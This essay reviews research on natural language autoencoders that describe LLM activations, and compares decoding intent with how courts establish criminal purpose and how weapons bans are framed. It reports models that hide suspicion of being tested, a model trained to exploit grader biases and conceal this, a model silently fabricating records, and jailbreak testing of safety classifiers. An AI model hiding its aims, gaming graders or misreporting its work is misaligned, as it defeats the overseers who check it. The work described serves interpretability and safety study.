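In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a method that needs neither questions nor labelled answers. An autoencoder is a network that turns its input into a code and then rebuilds the input from the code. In a natural language autoencoder, the code is a passage of English. It works like this:

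1. The researchers run text through the target model and record its activations *h* at one token, typically in a layer about two-thirds of the way through.
2. A verbaliser, which is a modified copy of the target model, receives *h* in place of one word in a fixed prompt. It writes a description *z* made up of four or five short snippets.
3. A reconstructor, which is another copy cut off after the same layer, reads *z* without seeing *h* and outputs an estimate *R*(*z*) of the activations.
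4. The researchers adjust both copies to make the estimate closer to the original.

The quantity they reduce is the average squared distance between the original activations and the rebuilt ones:

loss = average of ‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement: it earns more reward for descriptions that the reconstructor can turn back into activations more accurately. The researchers report success as the share of variance explained:

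share explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

If always guessing the mean gave an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder's error was 0.15, the share would be 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7.

Unmodified copies did not work. The verbaliser had never received activations in place of a word, so it wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5. They gave it passages cut off at random points and asked what a language model must be "thinking about" there. They acknowledge that this prompt "deliberately leads the witness". Training on the summaries brought the share explained to about 0.3 to 0.4, and the reinforcement stage raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the verbaliser's initial style helped keep the descriptions readable.

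Opus wrote the summaries from the text alone. The verbaliser therefore learned to describe a model's thinking from another model's guesses about it, and its training data didn't label which activations belonged to a plan and which to a supposition. The final reconstructions also omit between 20% and 40% of the variation in the activations, and the omitted part could include the difference between planning and imagining.

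### Editing a description to change a rhyme

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.6 to repeat the earlier study of planned rhymes, with the same line about grabbing a carrot. At the line break, the verbaliser's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

To test whether the model was using this information, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", and ran both versions through the reconstructor. The difference between the two results gave them a direction:

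Δ = *R*(edited description) − *R*(original description)

They scaled this direction to a chosen strength and added it to the model's activations at the line break. When the strength was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues count the steering as successful about half the time. Some of the other lines were garbled, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

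This is good evidence that "rabbit" in the description corresponded to something the model used, but not evidence about the attitude, because the researchers changed only what the poem was about. The word "plan" is the researchers' own and doesn't appear in the description they printed. That description presents the text as "likely completing a joke or rhyme about a rabbit", which would suit a reader's prediction equally well.

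In the rhyme test, the edited description contained the word "mouse", so the steering might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for a random odd number, but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers edited the descriptions to say that even numbers were penalised, and steered with the difference, the model gave odd numbers more often than it did after steering with a random direction. The edit contained neither the word "odd" nor any particular number.

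Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the description captured the model's "latent belief" about the reward. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the state could instead represent the instructions or be a disposition towards a certain output, since steering would affect each of these in the same way. Their objection seems right, because this edit, like the rhyme edit, changed the content (rewarded or penalised) but not the attitude. The result is also fragile, as the researchers could not reproduce the original behaviour through Anthropic's public service.

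### Suspecting a test

The most practical use of these descriptions so far has been to find out whether a model suspects it is being tested. A model that behaves well only because it suspects a test might behave differently in real use. In one run of a blackmail test like the one with Alex, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations included "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

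To measure this across many conversations, the researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each one and had the verbaliser describe the activations at each token. A language model then judged whether any of the descriptions showed awareness of a test. Two of the researchers checked 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with it 97% of the time. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a shorter account for general readers, gives these rates:

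| Conversations | Share with signs of suspecting a test |
|---|---|
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding problems | 26% |
| Real use of Claude.ai | Under 1% |

In the destructive coding test, the model never mentioned suspicion in its replies. Overall, the rate exceeded 5% on 10 of the 16 tests, and on 7 of those 10 the model never voiced suspicion.

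Nobody can directly observe what the model believed, so the researchers checked whether the measure changed when it should. They compared tests with real use, and also steered the model towards and away from awareness of being tested. The measure rose and fell as they predicted on all six tests where they tried steering. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to be more realistic. The measure fell or stayed the same on every one, although several differences were within the noise.

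These checks make it very likely that the descriptions track some difference in the activations. But as Šekrst and Geld argue, the checks don't show that the difference is a belief. A state that represented a benchmark's formatting, or how artificial a prompt looks, would respond to all three checks as a belief would. Some of the descriptions counted as signs of awareness support this reading. For example, "Consistent with swebench task format" describes the text without attributing a belief to the model.

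A better comparison would use conversations about tests in which the model is not being tested. The researchers found two by accident. Their method flagged two of 50 real sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and in both the user was designing a test. The method had apparently detected the topic of testing rather than a suspicion by the model that it was being tested.

The rates are also hard to interpret as probabilities. One description in 50 is enough to flag a conversation, so a false alarm in one description per thousand would wrongly flag about 5% of conversations if the errors were independent. On the blackmail test, the method found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it, probably because few of the 50 tokens fell in the short passage where the model did so. Running the verbaliser on every token of a long conversation is impractical because it writes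 about 500 tokens for each activation, but an inspector who sampled tokens could miss a brief decision to go ahead with an attack.

### False details in useful descriptions

The descriptions often contain false claims about the text the model was reading. In the rhyme study, one quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which was not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and that true claims were more likely to recur across neighbouring tokens. They therefore read the descriptions for repeated themes and treat them as hypotheses to check by other means.

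Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measured the problem in the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. Between 76.3% and 92.6% of the claims in the autoencoders' descriptions contradicted the source text or had no support in it. But a separate language model, given only a description and ten candidate passages, could pick out the one that came next at least 96.6% of the time. So a description can carry a lot of accurate information about the activations even when most of its claims are contradicted or unsupported by the source text.

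Better reconstruction doesn't make the claims more truthful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed about level during training. When Lek and colleagues trained three autoencoders of their own, unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved.

A reader can check claims about the text against the text itself, but there is no similar record for checking claims that "the model believes" or "the model plans" something. The researchers state that their analysis of false claims covers only claims about the text.

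### Where the verb comes from

Šekrst and Geld explain why a good reconstruction doesn't show that the whole description is true. They imagine a description of a state as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may contain all the information required for the reconstruction, which could then be just as good if the second part were false or missing. Claims about what a model "plans to" do would often be in the second part.

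The initial summaries are one likely source of such verbs. Lek and colleagues cite a study by Zhang and Turner in which autoencoders with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but produced descriptions that differed in plausibility. If different descriptions of the same activations allow similarly accurate reconstruction, the verbaliser's wording must depend partly on its starting point.

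The verbaliser can also draw on its own knowledge. In one experiment, an automated investigator examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of the systems that grade AI answers, and to hide this. Using an autoencoder, and without seeing the training data, the investigator discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% using other tools. This is the closest the method has come to revealing a hidden aim. But the verbaliser began as a copy of the same misaligned model, which had been trained on documents about those biases, so when it mentioned them it might have been drawing on those documents as well as the activations. This makes it harder to tell what the model was aiming at in a particular reply, though it hardly matters when investigating the model as a whole.

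There is good evidence that at least the content of the descriptions can come from the activations. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports a test on three versions of one model, each trained to conceal a different word. The researchers gave all three the same text and applied a verbaliser trained on the original model. Its descriptions revealed a different word for each version, so the verbaliser can't have relied on the text alone.

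Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, came closer to testing an attitude. They gave a model, Qwen3-8B, clerical tasks that it couldn't complete because a tool was broken, and kept the cases in which it made something up without saying so. They looked for phrases in the descriptions that suggested it knew it was doing this, such as "mock license records". Such phrases appeared, but the results varied too much between training runs for the researchers to use them to compare autoencoders. They also knew that the model had invented the records, but had no independent evidence that it was aware of doing so.

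Another of their tests has an independent answer. They showed the model 30 questions with the correct option marked by a black square, then one with a wrong option marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed. A second language model judged from the description whether the mark had caused the mistake. Performance on this test stopped improving early in training, and changes to the autoencoder that helped with other tasks did not help here. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may carry little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. If they are right, intentions will be harder to decode, because they depend partly on what the model would have done.

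### Swapping only the verb

A fairly simple experiment could test whether the verb reflects the activations. Suppose a model is working as an agent, and a description of its activations includes "the model plans to rename the file". A researcher could:

1. make a second description that is identical except that "plans to rename" becomes "imagines renaming";
2. run both through the reconstructor and compare how far each result is from the original activations;
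3. steer the model with the difference between the two results, and see whether it still renames the file.

The quantity to calculate in the second step is

cost of the swap = ‖*h* − *R*(*z* with "imagines")‖² − ‖*h* − *R*(*z* with "plans")‖²

A positive value means that "plans" fits the activations better. The third step should stop the model from renaming the file while leaving it able to answer questions about what renaming would do. If the model can no longer answer them, the steering has removed the content along with the attitude.

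The two measurements can come apart:

| Does "imagines" fit worse? | Does steering change what the model does? | What this would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The verb reflects something in the activations that affects action |
| Yes | No | The verb helps to identify the activations, but may describe their role wrongly |
| No | Yes | The reconstructor links the two verbs to different behaviour, but these activations don't favour "plans" |
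| No | No | Nothing supports the verb |

The third row shows why successful steering isn't enough. The reconstructor is itself a language model that has learned what "imagines" means, so steering with the difference might work like adding the word to the prompt.

Changing "plans" to "intends" would be a control. If this worsens the reconstruction as much as changing it to "imagines", the reconstructor is responding to the wording. Genre is another difficulty because "imagines" probably appears more often in descriptions of stories, and steering a model towards fiction might also stop it from acting. The researcher would therefore need matched pairs, with the same file and the same change of name, where the model does the task in one case and writes about a character who does it in the other.

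The first measurement may be too insensitive to detect a change of one verb. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, ran a similar test on factual claims, using one released autoencoder. The reconstruction from the right description was closer to the activations than those from descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when he compared the right description with a copy in which one claim was false, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the original was closer only 60.2% of the time. The 95% interval, 47.1% to 72.8%, includes 50%, so this may be no better than guessing.

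On average, a single false claim increased the reconstruction error by 0.06 degrees, while a light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees. If swapping a verb changes the error about as little as a false claim does, differences in wording could easily hide the effect, and a researcher would have to average over many descriptions to detect it. A null result would then be weak evidence that the attitude is absent from the activations.

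No published study appears to have carried out the verb swap. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reverses individual claims in descriptions and measures how much worse reconstruction gets, paying particular attention to false wording that helps reconstruction. Denamganaï tested only claims that could be checked against the conversation, and says that claims about what a model plans or intends remain untested. Šekrst and Geld propose a more general version of the experiment, in which researchers edit any claim about what a state does and steer with the difference, but they haven't run it.

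They also suggest that reports separate claims that identify a state from claims about what it does, and mark the second kind as hypotheses until someone has tested them by intervention. An inspector could adopt this now. The report on the planner would then have "pathogen" and "city" in one column and "plans to release it" in the other, marked as untested, and the report on the novelist might look the same.

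## How law establishes purpose without reading minds

Criminal courts regularly decide what people intended without decoding brain activity. They have to distinguish people who planned a crime from people who only fantasised about one or caused harm by accident.

### Four grades of guilt

Most American states classify mental states in the way the Model Penal Code does. The American Law Institute, an organisation of lawyers, judges and scholars, published this model for legislatures in 1962, and its website, The ALI Adviser, reproduces the definitions. This is how they apply to someone whose conduct infects a city with a pathogen:

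| Mental state | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the result is the person's "conscious object" | A laboratory worker releases the pathogen to infect people |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain | A worker dumps samples to save money, aware that people will almost certainly catch the disease |
| Recklessness | The person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | A worker notices that a container may leak and uses it anyway |
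| Negligence | The person should be aware of such a risk but isn't | A worker never checks the container |

Purpose is the closest of the four to what Bratman means by intention. Of his two bombers, the one who wants to terrorise the enemy kills civilians purposely, while the one who wants to destroy the factory kills them knowingly.

A person can act purposely without being sure of the circumstances. Someone who steals a flask hoping it contains the pathogen acts purposely with respect to its contents, even if they think it may be empty. A planner who has doubts can therefore still meet the highest grade of culpability.

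The two lower grades depend partly on facts outside the mind. Recklessness requires awareness of a risk, but the risk must also be unjustifiable, and ignoring it must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave. A surgeon and a careless driver could both be aware of a 5% chance of killing someone, but only the driver would be reckless. Negligence requires no awareness, so a decoder could at most confirm that the person hadn't noticed the risk.

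Jurors infer these states from what a defendant did and said, and from the circumstances. If a traveller says she didn't know that her suitcase contained drugs, jurors might consider who packed it, how much she was paid and whether she lied to the customs officer. These inferences are fallible. *Predicting the knowledge–recklessness distinction in the human brain* (Vilares, Wesley and colleagues, 2017) cites an experiment by Shen and colleagues in which people judged the mental state of characters in crime stories. Participants were good at recognising intentional, negligent and blameless characters, but confused knowing with reckless ones about 45% of the time.

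### The same pathogen, lawful or unlawful

Weapons law relies heavily on purpose because someone planning an attack and someone designing a vaccine may need the same material. The ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* explains that Article I of the treaty bans only types and quantities of dangerous pathogens that have no justification for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. A vaccine laboratory can lawfully hold a small sample of a pathogen that would be illegal to stockpile in large quantities.

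The treaty also covers weapons and equipment. The United States argued that it forbids only those whose design shows either that they could have no other use or that somebody intended them to be capable of the forbidden use. A design seldom reveals a purpose by itself, and the ICRC comments that few items would meet these criteria.

Congress made it a criminal offence to break the treaty's rule in the *Biological Weapons Anti-Terrorism Act of 1989*, and wrote into the Act that it was not meant to restrict peaceful research. The offence, now section 175 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code, applies to anyone who knowingly develops, acquires or possesses a biological agent "for use as a weapon", or who attempts, threatens or conspires to do so. The maximum sentence is life in prison.

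Congress changed the definition of "for use as a weapon" in 2001, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2013). The phrase originally did "not include" having an agent for peaceful purposes. It now "includes" having one for anything other than preventive, protective, genuine research or other peaceful purposes. Read literally, the new definition covers a person who keeps a pathogen for no peaceful reason but has no plan to attack anyone.

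Congress added a second offence in 2001, which applies to anyone who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or in a quantity that a peaceful purpose doesn't reasonably justify "under the circumstances". The prosecutor doesn't have to prove any plan. The jury can compare what the defendant had with what the claimed research would need, which is much easier than working out what the defendant wanted. But this comparison requires a physical substance, so it can't be applied to a mind that only thinks about a pathogen.

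Purpose is harder to establish this way when the research is defensive. The encyclopedia article *Biological Weapons Convention* notes that a rule based on intent blurs the line between defensive and offensive work. To test whether a vaccine would protect people against a new weapon, for example, researchers might make a little of the weapon. An offensive programme could begin with the same experiment and equally small amounts. An inspector would then learn almost nothing from the quantity, and researchers in an offensive programme would lie about their purpose. An inspector might learn more from what happens next, such as whether the work leads to a vaccine or to larger production.

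### Written plans and fantasies

The prosecution of Gilberto Valle depended on whether detailed written plans expressed an intention. Valle was a New York police officer who used a fetish website to discuss kidnapping, torturing and eating women he knew, including his wife. She found some of the conversations in 2012 and contacted the authorities. A jury convicted him of conspiring to kidnap, but the trial judge overturned the verdict. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the judge's decision by two votes to one in *United States v. Gilberto Valle* (2015).

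Valle had talked to 24 people on the site. Investigators classified his conversations with 21 as fantasy and with the other three as real. An FBI agent testified that people in the fantasy group said they were fantasising, while those in the real group said they were serious and shared women's names, photographs and details of past crimes. But he conceded that many of the same features appeared in both groups.

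The appeals court compared the "real" and "fantasy" conversations and found no material difference. Valle agreed to kidnap one woman for $4,000 in a "fantasy" conversation and another for the same price in a "real" one. In the "fantasy" conversation, he also agreed to a particular date and claimed to have logged the woman's movements. One evening he discussed kidnapping a woman in a "real" conversation and, an hour later, discussed kidnapping her in a "fantasy" one. The "real" plans also required him to kidnap women in Manhattan and Ohio on the day he was supposed to lure his wife to India or Pakistan.

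These conversations were rather like the matched pairs in a good test of a decoder. They shared a topic, a style and a level of detail, and the prosecution itself had labelled most of them innocent. A classifier that used dates, prices and photographs to detect intent would have flagged the innocent conversations along with the rest.

The strongest evidence concerned a former college friend of Valle's in Maryland. He discussed her with a man in England, Dale Bolinger, whom he knew only by a screen name, and sent him a document that he called a "blueprint" for abducting her. Later that month, he had lunch with her. The two judges in the majority and the dissenting judge, Chester Straub, disagreed about almost all of this:

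| Evidence | Majority | Dissent |
|---|---|---|
| The blueprint | Most of its details about the woman were false, and nothing showed that Valle obtained any of the materials it listed | He made no such document in any other conversation, and he may have falsified details because he didn't yet trust Bolinger |
| The lunch | He brought his wife and baby, and usually tried to see this friend when he was in Maryland | The two men had discussed the lunch in advance as a way to confirm their choice of victim |
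| Internet searches about kidnapping | They showed an interest, which doesn't prove intent | He made them in the same weeks as the planning |
| The date set for the abduction | It passed without discussion | The plan was still at an early stage, and the men had turned to other targets |

To convict Valle of conspiracy, prosecutors had to prove that he specifically intended a kidnapping and that at least one other person genuinely agreed to it. If one of two people only pretends to agree, there is no conspiracy, whatever the other believes. Even a perfect reading of Valle's mind would therefore not have been enough, because the jury also had to know what Bolinger intended.

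The majority held that if the evidence supports guilt and innocence equally or almost equally, a reasonable jury must have a reasonable doubt. Straub replied that choosing between plausible explanations is the jury's job. He pointed out that Bolinger had asked whether Valle would really go through with it, and Valle had said yes. After his arrest, Valle also told an agent that Bolinger was "more serious" than the others. Straub added that a conspiracy is a crime once people agree on a plan and take one step towards it, even if they later abandon it.

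Straub also accused the majority of circular reasoning. It had decided from the conversations that Valle was fantasising, then dismissed his searches because they occurred "in a context of deep fantasy". The criticism is fair because the searches were themselves evidence about whether he was fantasising. The lunch and the blueprint also had no counterpart in the innocent conversations, so comparing the two groups couldn't show what they meant.

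Still, the majority's view of the facts seems more convincing, mainly because of what Valle didn't do. Someone who intends a result normally looks for the means and notices when the plan fails. Valle had asked the woman for her address months earlier, but when Bolinger twice asked him for it, he said both times that he didn't have it to hand. Valle's mistrust of Bolinger could explain that, but not why nobody asked what had happened when the date for the kidnapping passed. The trial judge in *United States v. Valle*, Paul Gardephe, thought the silence about such dates made sense only if everyone understood that no kidnapping would take place.

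In a brief published by the digital rights group EFF (2015), the clinicians Frederick Berlin and Chris Kraft had argued that people commonly include friends and acquaintances in their fantasies, and that detailed violent fantasies are not always sexual. If so, the real names and photographs that impressed the investigators were weak evidence of a plan.

Under this decision, a written plan could still prove an agreement in another case. If Valle had bought the materials or given Bolinger the address, the same document would have been much stronger evidence of one. The appeals court also overturned his conviction for misusing a police database, which left him with no convictions. He had spent 20 months in detention before he was sentenced.

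### Knowing and reckless choices in a scanner

The experiment by Vilares and colleagues tested whether a brain scan could separate the two mental states that people in Shen's experiment confused. They scanned 40 adults with fMRI during a game about carrying contraband through a checkpoint:

1. The participant saw between one and five suitcases, exactly one of which contained contraband. If they agreed to carry a suitcase, they would get one at random.
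2. With one suitcase, they knew that they would be carrying the contraband. With five, they knew only that there was a 20% risk of it.
3. They also saw ten tunnels, some with guards in them, which showed the chance of a search. This ranged from 0% to 80%.
4. They decided whether to carry the suitcase.

Half the participants saw the chance of a search first, and the other half saw the suitcases first. The researchers trained classifiers on brain activity from the moment the suitcases appeared, using only trials in which the person went on to carry one. They compared the single suitcase, which they counted as knowledge, with each larger number, which they counted as recklessness:

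| One suitcase compared with | AUROC, search risk shown first | Correct | AUROC, suitcases shown first | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two (50% risk) | 0.678 | 55.3% | 0.259 | 32.2% |
| Three (33% risk) | 0.924 | 79.6% | 0.380 | 35.3% |
| Four (25% risk) | 0.820 | 75.7% | 0.349 | 34.2% |
| Five (20% risk) | 0.789 | 71.0% | 0.287 | 32.1% |

When people already knew how likely a search was, the classifiers distinguished certainty from a 20% to 33% risk with accuracy well above chance, but couldn't reliably distinguish it from a 50% risk. Vilares and colleagues suggest that the boundary between knowledge and recklessness may be more of a continuum, which might also help explain why people find it hard to judge.

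When people saw the suitcases first, the classifiers failed, and their AUROCs were oddly well below 0.5. This is reassuring because it suggests the successful classifiers in the other group weren't just detecting a busier picture. Reckless trials showed more suitcases on the screen, but the pictures were the same in both groups, so a classifier relying on that difference should have succeeded in both.

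The failure also makes it doubtful that the successful classifiers were detecting knowledge. A person who sees a single suitcase knows that it holds the contraband, whether or not they have seen the guards. If the classifiers detected that knowledge, they should have worked in both groups. The researchers suggest that participants may work out the risks only once they have all the information. If so, the classifiers may have depended on a calculation that people make when they are ready to decide. But the researchers found the same brain areas when they looked only at trials with no chance of a search, so the signal wasn't simply fear of being caught.

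Recklessness in the game also involved much less than recklessness in law. The instructions used the term "valuable content" instead of "contraband" to avoid putting off participants who disliked breaking the law. Nobody faced a real penalty or endangered anyone, so it's hard to say that the participants took an *unjustifiable* risk. Vilares and colleagues accept that knowledge and recklessness in law involve more than certainty and uncertainty. They take the involvement of the temporoparietal junction, an area linked to moral decisions, as a sign of the moral element, but that is another reverse inference.

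They are rightly cautious about using the method in court. Their classifiers needed a scan made at the moment of the choice, which would almost never exist for a real crime. The researchers also relied on common sense for their labels, assuming that someone who had seen a single suitcase knew what was in it. And they didn't study purpose, which matters most for a weapons ban because the planner and the vaccine designer could be equally certain about what is in a flask.

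### A brain test in a murder trial

In June 2008, an Indian court relied on a brain test when it convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé with arsenic. Sharma had agreed to take the test, called Brain Electrical Oscillations Signature (BEOS). According to the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, electrodes on the suspect's scalp record brain activity while an investigator reads out the prosecution's version of events in sentences such as "I bought arsenic", mixed with neutral ones such as "The sky is blue".

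Axxonet, a company that promotes BEOS, says the technique can tell remembering an event from knowing about it. Someone who has read about a poisoning knows it happened, but only someone who was there can remember taking part. The investigator in Sharma's case claimed to have found this "experiential knowledge" in her scan, and the judge cited the scan as proof. The court sentenced Sharma and her husband, Pravin Khandelwal, to life in prison.

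Psychologists distinguish between these two kinds of memory, but that doesn't mean a scalp recording can show which one a suspect is using, or what the memory is about. An innocent suspect who hears "I bought arsenic" may remember the police asking her about arsenic, or vividly picture buying it. She may also have bought some for another reason. To rule out such cases, the test's developers would need recordings from many innocent people who had faced the same accusations.

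BioEdge's *India uses controversial brain scan to convict murderer* reported that no independent study had validated the test and that it had not been peer reviewed. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2008), in *India Using Brain Scans to Prove Guilt in Court*, thought it looked like pseudoscience. Stanford Law School's *Update on Indian BEOS case* (2009) found "many serious flaws" in the judgment and reported that the Bombay High Court had released the couple on bail. According to the Carnegie Council's *Brain Scan Lie Detection* (2010), the court released Sharma for insufficient evidence but did not mention the brain scan. The court therefore left open whether other judges could rely on the test.

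In May 2010, India's Supreme Court ruled in *Smt. Selvi & Ors. v. State of Karnataka* on three techniques that investigators had used on people without their consent: questioning under drugs, the polygraph and a brain test called the Brain Electrical Activation Profile. The court held that compelling anyone to take these tests violates the right against self-incrimination in Article 20(3) of the constitution. As Slaw's *India's Supreme Court Rules Against Involuntary Tests* (2010) reports, it also found a violation of the due process the state owes people before restricting their liberty.

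Sharma had consented, so a ban on compulsory tests would not have helped her. But the court also held that the results of a voluntary test are not admissible by themselves, because people can't consciously control their responses. Courts can admit evidence that investigators discover with the help of a voluntary test. If a suspect's responses led the police to a hidden bottle of poison, for example, prosecutors could use the bottle but not the brain recording. The objection about conscious control would apply equally to an accurate decoder.

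Investigators continued to use BEOS after the ruling. Axxonet's *Brain Signature Profiling Using B.E.O.S* (2019) reports that two forensic laboratories had tested 605 people in 412 cases by 2018. These are the company's own figures, and they don't show how often the test was right.

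## What a fair ban on thinking towards weapons would have to show

Courts usually infer a purpose from what somebody has done. The imagined ban on digital minds would apply earlier, when a mind has only thought. The case for saying that such a ban needs a decoder of attitudes goes like this:

1. A fair ban must separate minds that aim at a weapon from minds that think about one for other ends.
2. Minds of both kinds represent the same things.
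3. So evidence about which concepts a mind is using can't support the ban by itself.
4. So the ban needs reliable evidence of attitudes.

A ban is "fair" here if a mind that complies with it runs little risk of suffering under it. Each of the four steps faces a serious objection.

### Controlling a thought whoever has it

Someone could reject the first step by arguing that society often controls dangerous things regardless of what their owners want. The legal philosopher Gabriel Mendlow, in *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (2018), points out that we readily punish people for possessing volatile explosives because of the danger. Under a licensing system, a quarry may keep explosives if it has a licence, but a collector without one breaks the law even if he only wants to look at them. Detailed knowledge of a weapon might be dangerous in the same way, since a thief could copy it from the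 novelist's mind or she could let it slip in conversation.

This may justify controlling some knowledge, but it replaces the ban with a different rule. An unlicensed novelist who thinks about the pathogen in detail breaks a licensing rule, so an inspector who reports her has made no mistake. She could only object that the rule demands too much. That objection has some merit, because a mind can't easily give up knowledge the way a collector can hand in explosives. The first step therefore still holds as a claim about bans on *aiming* at weapons, such as the imagined law.

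### A content rule in use

AI companies already apply content rules to their models' conversations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the system that guards Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its name refers to a written "constitution" of rules, which the developers used to generate training examples. It works in stages:

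1. A linear probe reads Claude's activations as Claude writes, and keeps scoring the conversation.
2. If the score passes a threshold, a second language model, trained for this task, examines the conversation as well.
3. The system combines the two scores and refuses to continue if the result is too high:

final score = 0.55 × (probe's score) + 0.45 × (second model's score)

The developers labelled each training conversation by whether it contained harmful content that called for a refusal. A planner and a vaccine designer who had identical conversations would therefore get the same result, as with the earlier probes for harmful requests.

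The researchers faced a problem that an attitude decoder would share. Two conversations can begin identically and only one turn harmful, much as a planner and a vaccine designer can reason identically until the last step. If training penalised errors equally at every token, the probe would learn to give the shared beginning a 50% chance of being harmful, although nothing in it is. The researchers therefore average the probe's scores over 16 tokens at a time and weight each average *z* in proportion to *e*ᶻ, so a passage scoring −4 has a relative weight of about 0.02 and one scoring 2 has a weight of about 7.4. The probe can then score the beginning as harmless with almost no penalty, and give a high score only when the harmful part appears. A monitor for intentions would likewise have to hold off until the mind made a decision, but the mind might never put that decision into words.

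The reported refusal rate is low. In a month of real traffic from December 2025, the probe sent about 5.5% to the second stage, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. This was a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system records its verdicts without acting on them. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the original system in 2025. The improvement is much smaller against the previous generation, which had a rate of 0.073% in their own comparison of four versions. Two intermediate versions refused less often than the final one (0.038% and 0.036%).

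The final version was the hardest to bypass. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying and found one serious weakness. Nobody found a single method that got the protected model to answer all eight test questions in at least half the detail of an unprotected model.

It is harder to tell how the system affects legitimate users. The 0.05% refusal rate covers all traffic, most of which presumably has nothing to do with weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that scientists doing legitimate work on pathogens send 1,000 of every million requests. The system would refuse 500 of the million. If 200 of those came from the scientists, it would be refusing a fifth of their requests, even though the overall rate was still 0.05%. On this point, Cunningham and colleagues say in their main text only that the probe flagged benign scientific requests more often than the other classifiers did.

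A refusal is a mild consequence, since a scientist can rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Errors that would be unacceptable in a rule that led to punishment can therefore be acceptable in one that only led to refusals.

### Whether planners and others represent the same things

The second step is too strong. As with the vaccine designer and the novelist, a decoder could often tell a planner from an innocent mind by the other concepts each uses.

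However, the argument holds even if only some innocent minds resemble planners. The novelist thinks about how her villain would avoid arrest, and someone who defends a city against attacks has to think about how an attacker would get materials. Suppose there are 1,000 such innocent minds and ten planners. A decoder that read every concept perfectly would flag all 1,010, and only one in 101 would be a planner. Better equipment couldn't improve that figure, because the decoder already reads the concepts correctly.

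One might still object to the third step that weak evidence is evidence. Suppose that ten million digital minds include ten planners, all among the 100,000 minds thinking about a pathogen. Learning that a mind is thinking about a pathogen raises the chance that it is a planner from one in a million to one in 10,000. This hundredfold increase would help an investigator decide where to look, but the mind is still almost certainly innocent. Concept evidence can therefore support an investigation under the ban, but not a finding that a mind has broken it.

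Some companies already use a conversation's topic to decide whether to examine it more closely. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI has a fast classifier that checks only whether a conversation is related to biology, and a second one that takes more compute and examines the conversations the first one flags.

### Acts, declarations and permits

The best objection to the fourth step is that rules don't have to depend on attitudes at all. A government could regulate what minds do, require them to declare their purposes, or issue permits:

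| Rule | What an inspector would check | A planner it could miss | An innocent mind it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ordering certain equipment without approval | Orders | One who is still working out the plan | A vaccine designer who forgets to apply |
| Declare the purpose of any work on pathogens | Whether the work fits the declaration | One whose work looks like honest research | One whose project changes halfway through |
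| No detailed thinking about pathogens without a permit | The topic of a mind's thoughts, and its permit | One who has a permit | The novelist, if she has none |

Only the permit rule requires an inspector to read thoughts, and a concept detector would be enough to enforce it. For most purposes, rules like these seem better than a ban on thought, because an inspector can check them and an honest mind can learn how to comply. But none of them forbids having a weapon as a goal, and a mind planning one can comply with each of them for a while. Someone who prefers these rules has given up the imagined ban and hasn't shown how to enforce it without a decoder.

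How much inspectors lose by not reading intentions depends on how far a planner can get by thinking alone. A planner who needs laboratory equipment has to order it, and an inspector can watch for the order. The strongest reason for wanting to read intentions is that a digital mind could design a weapon and send the design to an accomplice in one message, leaving very little time between its first visible act and the harm.

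### How many flagged minds would be planners

Even a decoder that recognised intentions would be wrong about most of the minds it flagged if planners were rare and innocent minds common. The following numbers are invented. Among 100,000 minds thinking about a pathogen, ten are planning an attack, and the decoder flags 95% of planners. The chance that a flagged mind is a planner is

(planners flagged) ÷ (planners flagged + innocent minds flagged)

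| False-positive rate | Planners flagged, on average | Innocent minds flagged, on average | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69% | 9.5 | 68,993 | About 1 in 7,300 |
| 1% | 9.5 | 1,000 | About 1 in 106 |
| 1 in 10,500 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 1 in 2 |

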